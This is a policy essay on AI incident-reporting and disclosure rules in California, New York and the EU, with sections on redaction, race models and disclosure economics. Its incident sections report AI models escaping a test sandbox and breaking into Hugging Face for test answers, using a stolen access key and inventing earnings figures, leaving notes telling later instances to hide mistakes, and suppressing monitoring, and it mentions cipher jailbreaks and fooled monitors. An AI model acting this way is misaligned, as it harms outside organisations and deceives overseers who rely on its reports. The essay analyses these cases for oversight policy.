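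Other laws partly fill the gap. Besides the SEC's rule on material cyberattacks, all 50 American states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Four disclosures in 2026

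The Hugging Face attack began during a test of OpenAI's models' hacking ability, for which the company had switched off the filters that normally restrict them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

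Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own, then announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, and it said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face therefore knew of the attack days before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

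OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come out. It happened in June, and OpenAI reported it to the Australian government in September. Those dates alone don't show whether the company was slow to find the problem or slow to report it. If its staff understood in June what had happened, it took far longer than even the 15 days California allows. If they found out in September, it could have met a 72-hour deadline, and the weakness was in its monitoring.

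On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one about three months later. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records or disclose what was in them.

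OpenAI's September disclosure, which was mostly about near misses, came after the company admitted on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had published a report on the episode the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They had found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI said that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting such episodes, and promised to write one.

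OpenAI published a framework on 16 September with six new safety incidents, all from training or testing. In one, a model found an access key in a public code repository, used it without permission and then made up earnings figures. Another model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. Models also left notes telling later instances of themselves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that such notes appeared in about 2 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries.

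Press accounts differ on how old the cases were. Free Press Journal dates the earliest to October, while Scripps News says that all six came from the previous six months.

### Which of these did the law cover?

The table applies the definitions to the four disclosures. New York's law was not yet in force, so its column is hypothetical. The deadlines for Hugging Face run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on whether any of the events met a legal definition, so the entries are only an interpretation of the definitions.

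| Event | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, had it applied | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Uncertain. No known injury; depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how far they raised catastrophic risk. If covered, due by 4 August | Same uncertainty. If covered, due by 23 July | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the rules reach a test that used an unreleased model. If covered, due by 25 July |
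| Australian Medicare portal | Probably not, unless it led to injury or involved deceiving OpenAI | Probably not, for the same reasons | Uncertain. Depends on how serious the access was, and the portal is outside the EU |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Uncertain, as for Hugging Face | Uncertain | Probably, for any serious breach, with the same doubt about tests |
| OpenAI's six cases | Probably not. Some fit the wording on deception, but the link to catastrophic risk is weak | Probably not | Probably not, since they caused no known serious harm |

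KQED goes too far in arguing that California's law did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident. It says the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law also has an item on deception, which excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and nobody had asked the models to get round OpenAI's own controls.

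A report still might not have been due, because the law requires both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. The models exploited a software flaw and communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, which a lawyer could describe as evasion without deception. The case for risk is stronger, but the company could argue that a raid for test answers does not "materially" raise the risk of a disaster with more than 50 victims. The notes about hiding mistakes are plainly deceptive, but they concern things like invented financial data, which makes a greater risk of catastrophe harder to show.

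The reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one with California anyway. When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He may have thought SB 53 did not fit. He may also have preferred the older laws' remedies, since he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits.

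### How broad the trigger should be

A narrow trigger spares officials trivial reports, but Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reporting to supply evidence for later rules. If California might not have required reports on four of the best-known AI safety events of 2026, its trigger is too narrow for that purpose.

OpenAI's voluntary framework goes much further. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that an event can qualify even if it causes no harm and isn't part of a pattern. The company says it will publish cases within 6 business days once they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a closer look, but OpenAI decides what is ready. It also called the six cases an initial set rather than a full account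 of known issues, according to News' *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* (2026).

Cases that involve third parties go through a slower track. Delaying publication is sensible, because a victim may need time to repair its systems before attackers read about the weakness, but the slower track should not delay telling the victim, who needs to know first.

OpenAI has also asked California to widen its law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would fit the Hugging Face attack well and probably Anthropic's breaches too. It would not cover a model that switched off its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else. A federal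 bill that Merken and Scarcella describe would cover that case, because it would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight.

The trigger for a report should probably be what the model did, with the estimate of catastrophic risk left until later. Companies could be required to report whenever a model enters a system without authorisation, disables or evades monitoring, or copies its own weights elsewhere. Engineers can usually establish those facts within days, but they could argue for months about whether an event "materially" raised the risk of catastrophe. This rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's breaches and at least one of OpenAI's six cases, the stolen access key. It would need to exempt actions that a test was meant to produce and that stayed inside the test. Companies could report minor repeated events, such as the notes in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries,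 as a monthly total with a few examples.

### Sorting the reports

More reports mean more work for officials. If four companies each sent 500 reports a month and an official spent two hours on each, reading them would take 4,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 25 people. In a Carnegie guide, Ziosi and others count triage, the sorting of incident information by urgency, among California's most important early choices. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and say the state will have to ensure that the government gets enough information about the serious ones.

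The form that SB 53 prescribes gives officials little basis for sorting reports. According to the text of the section on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. New York requires the same four things. Neither state requires the form to cover whether the model is still running, whether an outside victim knows about the incident, or whether other developers might have the same flaw.

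Those three questions would let a small office decide which reports to handle first. If a model is still active inside someone else's network, a phone call is needed within the hour. A victim who hasn't been told about the incident needs a call the same day. If widely used software has a flaw, other developers need a warning that doesn't mention who found it. Officials could read everything else in batches and look for patterns, such as the same kind of evasion at three companies. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in both states, and a separate queue would keep their reports from delaying those from companies.

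### The aviation model

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

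Two years later the American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of unsafe events to NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, puts the accounts in a public database and issues alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. It can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

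AI companies have the same problem United had. They have tried sharing information privately, as Cotra mentions, but it has not worked well. A trusted go-between might help. If Anthropic's staff noticed in April that a misconfigured test was letting models out, a prompt anonymous warning might have led OpenAI to check its own test environment before July, though the two failures may have had different causes.

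The aviation reporting system would only partly work for AI. With thousands of flights a day, it is easy to hide who sent a report, but an account of agents breaking into a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who read the news. The aviation system also mainly protects individual workers, who fear for their licences, while an AI incident report normally comes from the company that controls the danger. Promising not to punish a pilot who admits a mistake encourages honesty and does little harm, but promising the same to a company could excuse the choices that caused the incident.

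Airlines must report accidents, and a separate board investigates them and publishes its findings. AI companies could similarly report near misses confidentially but report publicly, after a short delay for repairs, whenever a model harms an outsider. Under that rule, Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches would be public, while most of OpenAI's six cases could be reported confidentially.

### Can the state use a report against the company?

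Bonta's lawsuit shows why company lawyers might worry about disclosure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report the company published a month later on how AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

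OpenAI has a point, because if only the companies that disclose incidents get sued, the next company to have one will disclose less. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such escapes, and that the others' silence doesn't prove they had none.

The state also has a strong case for using what it finds. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, and outsiders found the wiki posts, so OpenAI's candour was not the only reason either became public. Bonta's office had served a subpoena in September, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand from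 a group of states. A company that could block such questions by filing a report could easily escape responsibility.

A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The state could promise not to use a prompt and complete near-miss report as evidence when seeking a penalty, while remaining free to prove the same events from logs, emails and testimony. The protection would lapse if the company filed late, left out something important, or had harmed an outsider. SB 53's incident section contains no such promise, and it lets the attorney general pass reports to other agencies. A near-miss report filed in California is therefore kept from the public, but the company has no protection against the attorney general using it in a lawsuit.

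## What should stay secret, and who should see it instead

Hardly anyone thinks AI companies should publish everything. California keeps incident reports from the public, and even under total research transparency, model weights would stay closed. The argument is about which facts to withhold and who should see them instead. Companies and governments give four main reasons for secrecy: publication might help people planning harm, help attackers get past a company's defences, reveal trade secrets to rivals, or speed up a race between companies or countries. Each reason is sound for some facts, but a company can also use it to hide something embarrassing.

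### Help for people planning harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be hazardous. A general idea can be too, because proof that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to build one. Even pointing to facts that are already public can do harm, because it can show someone who wants to hurt people which of many possible methods work best.

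A report on testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons can create all of these hazards. A transcript of the model correcting a novice's mistakes with a dangerous virus contains hazardous data that no ordinary reader needs. If the report names the step where the model helped most, an attacker can learn where to use the model.

The overall score is a harder case, because a company could argue that publishing a high score would advertise its model to terrorists. But Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a fact often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the fact is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If one system card omits a biological risk score that all the others give, readers will guess why. Requiring every company to publish the score avoids this problem,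 because omitting it would break the rule.

Almost any bad safety result could help somebody misuse a model, so a company could call all such results hazardous. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously but warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A reasonable test for withholding a detail is whether publishing it would save a capable wrongdoer much work. By that test, a company could withhold a laboratory protocol but not the fact that it tested only ten people.

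### Help for attackers

A company also has to protect its own systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders or misaligned models could use a description of a company's safeguards to evade them. METR's researcher found ways to fool Anthropic's monitoring. If METR had published the exact methods before Anthropic fixed the flaws, anyone with access to the company's systems could have copied them.

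Most secrets of this kind need to be kept only temporarily, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once it is fixed. Delaying disclosure is therefore usually better than permanently redacting the information.

Vetted testers can look for flaws in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American governments' AI testing institutes non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past them, including requests disguised in a cipher and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters, so the public benefited without seeing a list of working attacks.

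The companies with the worst security gain the most from keeping it secret, and outsiders can't test a statement like "we have strong monitoring". A company could safely publish who attacked its safeguards, how long they had, how often they succeeded and whether it has fixed the flaws, because none of these facts reveals how the attacks worked.

### Trade secrets

Companies spend heavily on finding better ways to train models, and they would have less reason to do so if rivals could copy the results at once. Bostrom lists the usual defences, such as patents, non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Facts that seem minor can also be valuable, so Charnock and colleagues would delay telling the public whether an internal model is a variant of a released one.

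Companies can abuse trade secrecy by claiming it for anything commercially awkward. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would let a company redact key intellectual property only if it isn't very relevant to risk. This rule works well for secrets such as a cheaper way to clean training data. It is harder to apply when the secret makes the model dangerous, as with a new design that reasons in a form people can't read. The company could then say publicly that its staff can't read the model's reasoning, and show the design only to experts.

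Companies may also fear that outside experts would leak. Greenblatt guesses that experts working inside a company would be less likely to leak than its employees, but he thinks companies could rationally expect the experts to put damaging evidence in a report. A trade secret rule should not protect companies from that kind of exposure.

### How knowing a rival's strength could make a race worse

The argument about races is the least intuitive of the four, because it implies that accurate information could make everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

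Each team has an ability somewhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

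Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

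The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team. If enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own ability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak team takes more risks. A dangerous winner is then possible only if all the teams are weak. When abilities are public, a dangerous winner is possible whenever a second team is close behind the leader. Both situations become less likely as *µ* grows, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster, so public knowledge is more dangerous when *µ* is large.

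Teams take the most care when they don't even know their own ability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. This assumption is much less realistic now that companies routinely compare their models on benchmarks.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

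| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of ability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the row with enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 1, publishing both teams' abilities cuts the risk from 56 to 42 per cent, an exception to the usual summary of this paper, that more information means more danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when ability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

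The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, the higher score always wins, precautions always slow teams down, only the winner can cause a disaster, and teams can't make agreements. It also considers only information about teams' ability, while most of what the state laws make companies publish is about precautions. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about disclosing facts such as how fast a company's unreleased models are improving, but not about disclosing safety frameworks.

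### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, with two countries, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the scores and on a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness:

chance that country 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × gap))

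Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the gap is country 1's score minus country 2's. If *m* is 0, each country has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent.

When countries publish their abilities, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners is pointless. But if they turn out to be close, they cut corners to win. This danger outweighs the benefit of reduced competition only when small leads are decisive. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below.

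Some argue that an honest Soviet disclosure would have calmed the Cold War missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American air force officials believed they were far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But by 1965 the United States had over 1,000, so most of the build-up came after it knew the truth.

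Other cases support secrecy. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 pushed the United States to speed up its own programme, and it launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race among its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

AI may also be more dangerous than the basic model suggests, because companies that lose the race can cause accidents too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any company had won the race. When every competitor's precautions affect the total risk, each one slows itself down by taking precautions but shares the benefit with the others. Suppose two countries with enmity of 0.9 contribute equally to the risk, and neither knows its own ability. The formula then gives 45 per cent less safety than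 if only the winner's precautions affected the risk, provided the countries were not already fully safe.

Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI is. Several companies sell models of similar ability, which suggests that a small lead often doesn't last. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. That possibility is a better reason than trade secrecy for redacting METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, since a rival that learned how fast Anthropic was moving might speed up too. But it is still a weak reason to withhold the details, because METR had already published its headline estimate, and a rival would react to that.

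### Whether full openness removes the prize

The AI Futures Project wants to shrink the prize for winning a race through total research transparency. It expects this to calm the race because nobody would gain much from a discovery that every rival could copy at once. This conflicts less than it seems to with the argument of Armstrong and colleagues, who ask what happens when teams can see who is ahead but the prize stays the same.

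The leader's safety is Δ ÷ *e*, its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the leader starts 0.5 ahead and enmity is 1, so it chooses safety of 0.5. Shared research would narrow the lead, perhaps to 0.1. If enmity stayed at 1, safety would fall to 0.1. If enmity fell to 0.1 because a rival's victory hardly mattered any more, the leader could be completely safe. If enmity fell only to 0.5, safety would be 0.2, still worse than under secrecy. Companies would still compete over computing power and closed training data, so the prize would shrink but probably not disappear. Openness would therefore improve safety only if it reduced enmity by a larger proportion than it reduced the lead.

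The argument for openness is stronger when it concerns whether rivals are still racing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that share a risk of disaster, which grows as they advance the technology. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't monitor each other properly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. Companies could end this standoff sooner if they could see who was still training larger models, which they could reveal without publishing any algorithms.

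### How many algorithms would leak

The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that, under its three designs, about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak out with total research transparency, 47 per cent with filtered transparency and 14 per cent with algorithmic security. Total transparency does not reach 100 per cent because some progress comes from better training data, and much of that data would stay closed. The project's members say they aren't security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

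By these figures, full openness leaks only 20 percentage points more than a system that lets researchers go home in the evening and releases reports approved by both governments. Confining the researchers would prevent much more leakage, but about one part in seven would still leak. The project doubts that anyone can reliably keep algorithms from the most capable states, so it would rather slow the discovery of new ones. Most improvement would come from larger training runs, which are easier to see.

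The project still recommends full openness because it fears bad regulation more than it fears covert projects. It would rely on tracing chips to limit those projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project thinks customer records from Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC and others could help inspectors find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips.

The remaining 1.5 per cent would still leave 150,000 chips missing out of every ten million. If published algorithms made each of those chips four times as productive, a secret project using them could do the work of 600,000 chips running the old methods. The leak estimates and the chip estimate therefore need to be read together, because more leaking makes each missing chip more dangerous.

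### China

Without an agreement, American companies that published their algorithms would be giving them to Chinese competitors and the Chinese state and getting nothing in return. People who see Chinese superiority in AI as the main danger will consider this reason enough to reject total research transparency.

Even people who want a deal can object to publishing before one is made. In the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reader who accepts most of the plan argues that algorithms and computing power will probably be the most valuable things countries can bargain with. *The IAEA Solution*, a game-theory paper, describes a bargain in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that had already published everything would have no discoveries left to offer. Even without prior publication,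 when the rewards of being ahead are large, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries.

Leaked algorithms could also help a weaker country catch up with the leader, which could make it more likely to use a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when countries use a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

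Another commenter thinks the AI Futures Project is naive about China. The commenter argues that a negotiated settlement is only one of China's options, and that persuading it to accept one would rank among the greatest diplomatic achievements in history. The project replies that the present situation is terrible for China, and that its leaders will realise this as American models improve. They may well realise it, but they could also respond to falling behind by stealing more or building faster.

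Bostrom cites an essay by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that a country that is open in peacetime ends up militarily stronger, even if it has no deal with its rivals and they keep their secrets. But Bostrom points out that a country may be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, because its secrets leak. Inventing faster then only moves both sides towards more destructive weapons. If AI works the same way, the leader has a reason to slow down, but still no reason to publish its algorithms unilaterally.

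Unless there is a deal, these arguments support keeping the most powerful training methods closed and making the evidence about risk as open as possible.

### One test result for three audiences

Tiered disclosure gives different amounts of detail to the public, vetted experts and a regulator. Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps novices plan how to make a known biological agent. It recruits 100 people with no training in biology, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and asks experts to grade their plans. With the model, 30 of 50 people produce a workable plan, compared with 20 of 50 without it. This increase of 20 percentage points is below the 25-point danger threshold the company set before the test.

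The company could truthfully report that the model "stayed below our threshold". But with groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points, so the test can't show that the model is below the threshold.

| Audience | What it receives | What it doesn't receive | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Both scores, the size of the groups, the range of uncertainty, the threshold and when the company set it, who ran the test, what the company did next | The agent, the tasks, the transcripts, which step the model helped with | Notice that the threshold lies inside the range, and ask for a larger test |
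| Vetted experts | Everything about the test, including the tasks, marking scheme and transcripts, and the model without its filters | Business plans and training methods that don't affect the result | Find errors in the test, repeat parts of it and publish a verdict |
| Regulator | The public report, the experts' full verdict, details of the safeguards, a history of internal use | Its own copy of the most dangerous transcripts | Question staff, demand another test and, where the law allows, fine the company or delay a release |

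The experts might find that the people with the search engine had only two hours while the people with the model had a whole day, which would make the model look more helpful than it is. They might also find that the markers rejected workable plans because the wording was clumsy. The public could not detect either mistake from the scores, but the experts could report both without naming the agent.

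A regulator needs to know how the company behaved and to have the power to act, but it doesn't necessarily need the most detail about everything. The experts need the biological details. A government office that collected the most dangerous transcripts from every company would be a tempting target for thieves, so officials could inspect the transcripts at each company instead.

A company choosing its own experts could pick friendly ones. Greenblatt suggests letting any group apply to review a company's risk report and choosing among the applicants by published criteria. An applicant might have to put down a large deposit, collect signatures or have a government's backing. It would also have to show that it could keep secrets, and its members might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. The deposit would favour rich groups, so signatures or government backing would suit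 small research institutes better. Several groups with different outlooks would be harder to capture than one.

### Confidential reports in Europe, redacted ones in America

The EU and the American states would treat this test differently. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office could read sensitive details of the test, but the public might never see the result. In California, the company would have to publish a summary of the result but could redact sensitive parts, and the state would not automatically get the unredacted version.

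A European company has less reason to leave things out, because its main reader is an official. But if the AI Office misjudges a test, few people outside it could notice. Californians can compare companies and complain about a vague summary, but they can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous protocol or a bad test. California could ask companies to send the unredacted report to a secure state office on the day they publish the redacted one, and the EU could require every company to publish a summary covering the same items.

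Neither California nor New York requires a company to show the full result to independent biologists. Illinois will come closest when its yearly audits begin in 2028, but the auditors will judge only compliance and may know nothing about viruses.

### Who decides what to redact

Someone has to apply these principles line by line, and whoever decides what to redact has a lot of power over what readers can conclude.

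| Who decides | Check on abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company, as METR accepted in 2026 | The evaluator can tell readers when a redaction matters | The evaluator needs the company's goodwill to keep its access |
| The company, under a published policy with outside reviewers | Reviewers report whether each redaction follows the policy and whether it hides evidence of risk | The company writes the policy, and nobody can reverse a redaction |
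| The company, on grounds listed in a law, as in SB 53 | The company must explain its redactions and keep the unredacted text | Nobody has to check the explanation |
| A regulator | It can refuse a redaction | It needs time and expertise, and may want to hide its own mistakes |

Under Greenblatt's proposal, reviewers would judge separately whether each redaction follows the company's policy and whether it is reasonable. The second judgement matters because a company could write a policy broad enough to allow unreasonable redactions. The company would also have to flag any redaction that hides information important to judging the risk, and could respond to criticism before the report came out. Anthropic's new agreement with METR, which limits redactions to categories set in advance, comes close to this proposal.

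SB 53 lists the grounds on which companies may redact what they publish. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* names trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and the statute also accepts public safety and compliance with other laws. A company must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so the attorney general could check an old redaction during an investigation. But fear of starting a race is not on the list, so a company that wanted to hide how fast it was progressing for that reason would have to call the information a trade secret or a matter of national security.

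Anthropic itself decided which details to remove from METR's November study, and a different rule could have changed the outcome. Under Greenblatt's policy, reviewers would probably have objected to the removal, because facts about how fast AI is improving itself are very relevant to risk. If SB 53 had covered the study, Anthropic could have claimed trade secrecy, and the claim would have stood unless the state challenged it. A regulator could have allowed the company to withhold its methods but ordered it to publish the estimates.

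A combination would probably work best. The company would redact its reports under a published policy, reviewers would object where they thought it had gone too far, and a regulator would settle only the disputes, by a fixed deadline. If four companies each published four reports a year with 20 redactions in each, and reviewers contested one in ten, the regulator would have to decide 32 cases a year instead of 320. Each security redaction could also have an expiry date, by which the company would have to fix the flaw and publish the details, or explain why it hadn't. The reviewers should be free to criticise the regulator's decisions in public, because an official who approved a model that later caused harm would have a personal reason to keep the file secret.

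## Whether companies look for bad news and tell the truth about it

Redaction rules apply only to information a company already has. If a company never runs a test, it has no results to redact. If it runs the test but lies about the result, the lie will also be in the unredacted report. A disclosure law therefore also depends on whether companies look for problems and whether anyone can catch their false statements.

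### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who know the quality of their goods may reveal it even if no law requires them to. Suppose five companies know how safe their models are, and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They can stay silent but cannot lie. If they all stay silent, buyers assume the average, which is 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish their scores. Buyers now know that the silent companies average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score.

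Companies may disclose even bad results if buyers treat silence as a sign of worse ones. Economists call this unravelling. It also requires buyers to know that the company has the information, publication to cost little, and someone to punish lies. Few of these conditions hold for AI companies. Outsiders often don't know which tests a company ran, and publishing a result can reveal trade secrets.

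Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested the last condition in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or send a blank message, but could not misstate it. The second player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. In theory, every first player with a 2 or more should show it, so a blank message should mean 1.

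Players with high numbers showed them, but many with low numbers stayed silent and benefited, because the guessers assumed that a blank message hid a better number than it usually did. On average, the silent players had judged the guessers' trust accurately. When the guessers learned the true number after every round, they became more suspicious and the results moved closer to what the theory predicted.

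Film studios seem to benefit from the same trust. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied films that studios released without first showing them to critics. These films were worse than average, yet they took 10 to 30 per cent more at the American box office than similar films that critics had seen in advance.

Readers get little feedback when the danger is a rare catastrophe, because those who trust a silent company may not find out for years that they were wrong to. Specialists are harder to fool than filmgoers, but even they noticed Google's missing model card only because Google had promised one. If a law lists the documents every company must disclose, a missing document is just as noticeable, even to people who would not otherwise have known to expect it.

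### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

If a law makes companies publish whatever they find, they can avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. In a 2012 analysis, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that compulsory disclosure is better for information companies already have, but that voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more, since they can keep a bad result to themselves. Either rule can therefore be the better one for the public.

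Suppose a company thinks its model has an 80 per cent chance of passing a safety test. A published pass is worth 10 to the company, a published fail costs it 50, the test costs 1, and silence is worth 0. If publication is voluntary, the company publishes a pass and hides a fail, so testing is worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average. If publication is compulsory, testing is worth 8 − 10 − 1 = −3 on average, so the company is better off not testing.

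If publication is compulsory, the company tests only when it is more than 85 per cent sure of passing, compared with more than 10 per cent under the voluntary rule. A compulsory rule therefore discourages testing by the companies with the most reason to worry about their models.

The example leaves out two things. Customers, journalists or a court may hold a company's silence against it. A company that finds a flaw can also fix it, which should make the published fail less damaging. The table adds both to the example, and then adds a law that makes the test itself compulsory.

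| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | 8 − 1 = 7 | 0 | Tests, and hides a fail |
| Compulsory publication | 8 − 10 − 1 = −3 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| The same, but silence costs 5 | −3 | −5 | Tests and publishes |
| The same, but a fail costs only 10 once the company has fixed the flaw | 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 | 0 | Tests, fixes and publishes |
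| Compulsory testing and publication, with a fine of 10 for skipping the test | −3 | −10 | Tests and publishes |
| The same, but the company may choose an easier test with a 95 per cent pass rate | 9.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 6 | −10 | Takes the easy test |

A fine for skipping the test works like public suspicion, except that the state sets the amount. If officials notice only half of the skipped tests, the fine has to exceed 6 units for the company to choose testing. If each unit in the example stood for 10 million dollars, testing would cost the company 30 million dollars on average, and a fine of 1 million dollars, California's maximum, would not change its decision.

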